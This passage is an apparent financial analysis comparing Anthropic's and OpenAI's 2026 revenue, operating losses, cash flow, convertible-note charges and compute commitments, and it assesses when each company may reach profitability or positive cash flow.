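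Anthropic has copied the scale and length of OpenAI's orders while staying closer to Amodei's rule that a company should survive a very weak outcome. It raised a great deal of money in 2026, and in the ordering model, a company with more cash can safely place a larger order.

The next few years will test that judgement, because Anthropic's payments rise sharply. It owes $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, about what it earns now. From then until the end of 2030, it owes an average of $116 billion a year. To cover that, its sales would have to rise more than 40% above October's pace.

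## What the 2026 results say about the two dates

Anthropic's prospectus gives its results for the first three quarters of 2026. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, but reporters have obtained many of the same figures from investor documents and unnamed people.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Type of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
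| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | Prospectus; first quarter by subtraction |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 | Prospectus; first quarter by subtraction |
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | +2.24 | +2.46 | Press summaries of the prospectus; first quarter by subtraction |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| Revenue | about 5.7 | 6.7 | 10 | Leaks to the press; first quarter worked back from reported growth |
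| Operating result | – | – | −13.5 | Financial Times report |
| Adjusted operating result | – | −10.1 | −10.9 | Margins in leaked investor documents, multiplied by revenue |

Rijo quotes Anthropic's revenue and operating results from the filing and notes that the 2026 accounts are unaudited. The adjusted results for the second and third quarters come from 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the amended prospectus. Deutscher (2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $536 million in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, but the figure in the filing is $567 million.

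Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, attributes OpenAI's third-quarter revenue figure to The Information and Bloomberg. The Wall Street Journal saw documents showing adjusted operating margins of −150% and −109% for the last two quarters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) explains that the dollar losses follow from those margins.

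Leaked margins can be wrong by several points. In October, Bloomberg put Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted margin at 11%, but the filing later showed 15%. A four-point error in OpenAI's margin would change its third-quarter loss by only about $0.4 billion.

Anthropic's third-quarter result was about $13 billion better than OpenAI's, with or without the adjustments. Including pay in shares, OpenAI's costs were about $23.5 billion, $6 billion more than Anthropic's $17.5 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $7 billion lower, although the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently.

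OpenAI's margin improved between the second and third quarters, but its loss grew. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion, while costs, excluding stock-based pay, rose by a little over $4 billion, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that ratio continued, the margin would keep improving, but only towards −25%. To break even, OpenAI has to add revenue faster than costs, which it did not do in its best quarter so far.

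### Anthropic's result on five measures

| Measure | Period in 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash flow from operations | First half | +3.93 |
| Free cash flow | First half | about +3.45 |
| Adjusted operating result | Nine months | about +4.1 |
| Operating result | Nine months | −1.26 |
| Net result | Nine months | −104 |

Writers have described Anthropic in opposite ways depending on which of these measures they used. Mowshowitz wrote that "Anthropic is profitable", citing its cash flow. A week later, ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that "profit is still elusive", citing the net loss.

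Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). The company had told investors to expect a profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported. It made $974 million on $11.6 billion. But it had lost $1.67 billion in the first quarter, so it still had an operating loss for the first half of the year.

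Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter after deducting a noncash charge of $1.96 billion for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

*Adjusted operating profit*, which leaves out the donations and pay in shares, rose slightly in the third quarter but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. Nolan attributes the fall largely to expensive short-term compute. Anthropic's total compute bill rose from 48% of revenue to 58%. Other costs included in the measure fell from about 32% of revenue to 27%, which offset half of that increase.

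In September, The Irish Times reported that Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable for a second straight quarter. That turned out to be true only of the adjusted figure.

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, Tully reports. The company spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, despite an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months.

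Share-based pay and donations account for half of the $4.6 billion gap between the operating loss and the cash flow from operations. The other $2.3 billion probably includes interest on Anthropic's cash, advance payments from customers and bills that were not yet due. Anthropic earns interest for as long as it holds the cash, but unpaid bills help cash flow only once, because the company still has to pay them.

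### The $23.3 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss in the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. According to 财经网, $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. OpenAI's 2025 accounts included the same kind of charge.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose investors lend a company $1 billion through notes that convert into 10 million shares, then worth $100 each. If the shares rise to $250, the notes are worth at least $2.5 billion, because the holders could exchange them for shares worth that much. A company that carries the notes at their current value has to record the extra $1.5 billion as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money. If the shares then fell to $200, it would record a gain of $500 million.

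When the notes convert, the lenders receive $2.5 billion of shares for the $1 billion they put in, and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. This cost to shareholders depends on how much investors think the company is worth, and it grows when the business does well. It doesn't affect whether customers pay enough to cover Anthropic's costs.

ABC News reports that the accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss over nine months. The operating loss accounts for part of the rest, leaving roughly $9 billion of other costs, nearly all from the first half. Neither ABC News nor 财经网 explains these costs, which may also result from the same financing.

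Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already. Once they become shares, Anthropic no longer has to revalue them, so its later net results should be much closer to its operating results. A net profit for 2026 is almost impossible, since the company would have to make up $104 billion in one quarter.

### Whether Anthropic has beaten 2028

Under the January 2026 forecast, the clearest source for Anthropic's date, the company's cash flow would turn positive in 2028, but it was already positive in the first half of 2026. Anthropic is also likely to report an adjusted operating profit for the full year, because only a fourth-quarter loss of more than $4.1 billion would prevent one.

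A full-year operating profit is less certain. Anthropic would need an operating profit of more than $1.26 billion in the fourth quarter. At October's pace, its revenue for the quarter would be about $20 billion, so it would need a margin of a little over 6%. Its margin was 8% in the second quarter, but in the fourth it is paying for much more short-term compute, and the capacity it rents from SpaceX reaches full size in December.

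The sequence of Anthropic's quarterly results fits Amodei's argument that an AI company makes a profit when demand exceeds the compute it ordered. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, growing much faster than its compute costs. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. With swings this large, a company can have a profitable quarter in a year of losses, or a profitable year followed by a worse one.

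Anthropic has also raised the amount it must earn in 2028. Its January forecasts implied revenue of roughly $100 billion that year, and it has since signed much larger contracts. Deutscher reports that its purchase commitments have grown from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion, and that it has also signed large leases.

The next table gives a rough estimate of how this affects the date. Anthropic's costs, excluding compute, stock-based pay and donations, ran at about $18 billion a year in the third quarter. The table adds that amount to the payments already due under the company's commitments and compares the total with October's annualized revenue of $81 billion.

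| Period | Committed payments ($ billion a year) | Other costs ($ billion a year) | Revenue needed ($ billion a year) | Compared with October's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to September 2027 | 70 | 18 | 88 | 9% higher |
| October 2027 to the end of 2030, on average | 116 | 18 | 134 | 65% higher |

Anthropic should therefore be able to avoid burning cash until the autumn of 2027 with fairly modest growth. In 2028 it may need about a third more revenue than it seems to have expected in January. The payments probably start below the average and rise, which would make 2028 easier than it looks in the table. But Anthropic will presumably hire more people and buy compute it hasn't yet ordered.

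Free cash flow may turn negative first. Tully notes that Anthropic, which has spent very little on equipment so far, now plans to buy some of its own chips and equip data centres that other companies run. Because companies spread the cost of these purchases over several years in their accounts, Anthropic could report an operating profit in 2027 and still burn cash, the reverse of its position in the first half of 2026.

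### Early-2026 forecasts and the results

| $ billion | Forecast for 2026, made early that year | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's revenue | 18 | 33.2 in nine months |
| Anthropic's cash flow | Negative, amount not leaked | about +3.45 in six months |
| OpenAI's revenue | 30 | 35 expected for the year |
| OpenAI's cash burn | 25 | 45 expected for the year |

Both companies beat their revenue forecasts, but by very different amounts. With three months left in the year, Anthropic had already exceeded its full-year forecast by 84%. If revenue continues at October's pace through the fourth quarter, its 2026 total will be about $53 billion, close to the $55 billion it had forecast for 2027.

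OpenAI expects to beat its revenue forecast by 17% and exceed its forecast cash burn by 80%. The Information reported on 1 December that spending had accelerated sharply in the second half, citing people familiar with the company's finances. According to 杨, OpenAI expected the $25 billion at the start of the year.

The same comparison looks better for OpenAI over two years. Its forecast cash burn for 2026 and 2027 together has barely changed since February, and it now expects $48 billion more revenue in that time. If OpenAI is right, it has brought forward spending that will pay off in 2027, but the extra revenue has not arrived yet.

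Anthropic's results also partly reflect an unusual year. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Williams calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances, and suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. If so, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the compute it has ordered.

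October's figures don't support the saturation theory. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose 14% that month, from $71 billion to $81 billion. Three months at that rate would produce 48% growth, almost the same as in the third quarter. Growth had slowed from its spring peak but did not slow further in October, the one month for which a figure exists.

### OpenAI's newer forecasts and the 2030 date

In September, the Financial Times revealed OpenAI's July presentation, which projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow. Dey (2026) relayed the story for Reuters in *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, but Reuters could not verify it. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* gives the same total. The December forecasts cover only 2026 and 2027.

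| OpenAI's forecast cash flow ($ billion) | February 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | −25 | – | −45 |
| 2027 | −57 | – | −40 |
| 2028 to 2030 | −97 | – | – |
| **2026 to 2030** | **−179** | **−278** | – |

The later reports don't give a figure for 2030 alone, so nobody outside OpenAI and its investors can tell whether the company still expects positive cash flow that year. As a rough test, if OpenAI burns $85 billion in 2026 and 2027, as it now expects, the July total leaves $193 billion of cash burn for 2028 through 2030, twice as much as in February. This comparison assumes that OpenAI defined cash flow the same way each time and hasn't changed the July total.

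To break even exactly in 2030, OpenAI would have to burn the whole $193 billion in 2028 and 2029, or about $97 billion a year. Its cash flow would then have to improve by $97 billion in 2030, not much more than the $90 billion improvement it forecast for that year in February. The July presentation also forecast higher 2030 revenue to support the improvement, $350 billion instead of about $280 billion.

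The original surplus of $39 billion is much harder to fit in, because OpenAI would have to burn about $116 billion in each of the two years before and then improve by $155 billion in one year. The other possibility is that OpenAI still burns cash in 2030 and the date has slipped to 2031 or later. If the burn were the same in all three years, it would be about $64 billion a year.

The July figure might also add up only the years in which OpenAI burns cash, as some reports did with earlier forecasts. This is less likely, because both Dey and Milwaukee Sun describe the $278 billion as running to 2030. If the figure does cover only the cash-burning years, the matching February total is $218 billion, and OpenAI could have a surplus in 2030 that isn't counted.

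The 2030 date therefore remains possible, but OpenAI has less room for error than it did in February. It has already moved the date back once, from 2029, and has since increased its projected cash burn. According to Dina, the Journal judged in November that the company "remains far off from profitability".

### Two months without growth

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same two months later. Forlini, citing the Journal and its unnamed sources, reports that the November figure was about 20% below the company's internal forecast. That implies a forecast of around $62 billion, which would have required growth of about 12% a month in October and November.

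The Journal partly attributes the shortfall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that can explain only a small part of it, because the model came out in the second half of November, when revenue had already been flat for about six weeks. Competition from the cheaper models that Anthropic and Google released that autumn better explains October. According to Dina, Bloomberg had listed "aggressive price cuts" among the causes of OpenAI's strong third quarter. Lower prices also mean OpenAI needs more usage to earn the same amount.

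OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". It also said it was growing fast into an "increasingly diversified business" and was still very early in realising the technology's economic potential. These statements are consistent with the Journal's figure, because the doubling happened before the two flat months and advertising is still too small to change the total much.

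OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates annualized revenue. Forlini points out that companies can base the figure on a quarter, a month or even a single day, so a change of method could hide growth or make it appear where there was none. OpenAI's full-year forecast of $35 billion suggests that the slowdown is real. The company took in about $22.4 billion in the first nine months, so it needs $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter to meet the forecast. Annualized revenue of $50 billion equals $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI seems to expect almost no growth before the end of the year.

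OpenAI forecasts $105 billion of revenue in 2027. If it starts the year with $50 billion of annualized revenue, it has to grow by about 11% a month to reach that total, and would finish the year at about $175 billion annualized. The 11% is nearly the rate it had planned for October and November. It equals 37% a quarter, compared with 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and almost 50% in the third. OpenAI has therefore grown that fast before, but not for a whole year at this size.

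The 2027 burn forecast depends on this growth. Revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply spending of $145 billion. If revenue only doubled to $70 billion and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $75 billion. It would then reach 2028, the most expensive year in its February forecast, with $35 billion less cash than it now expects.
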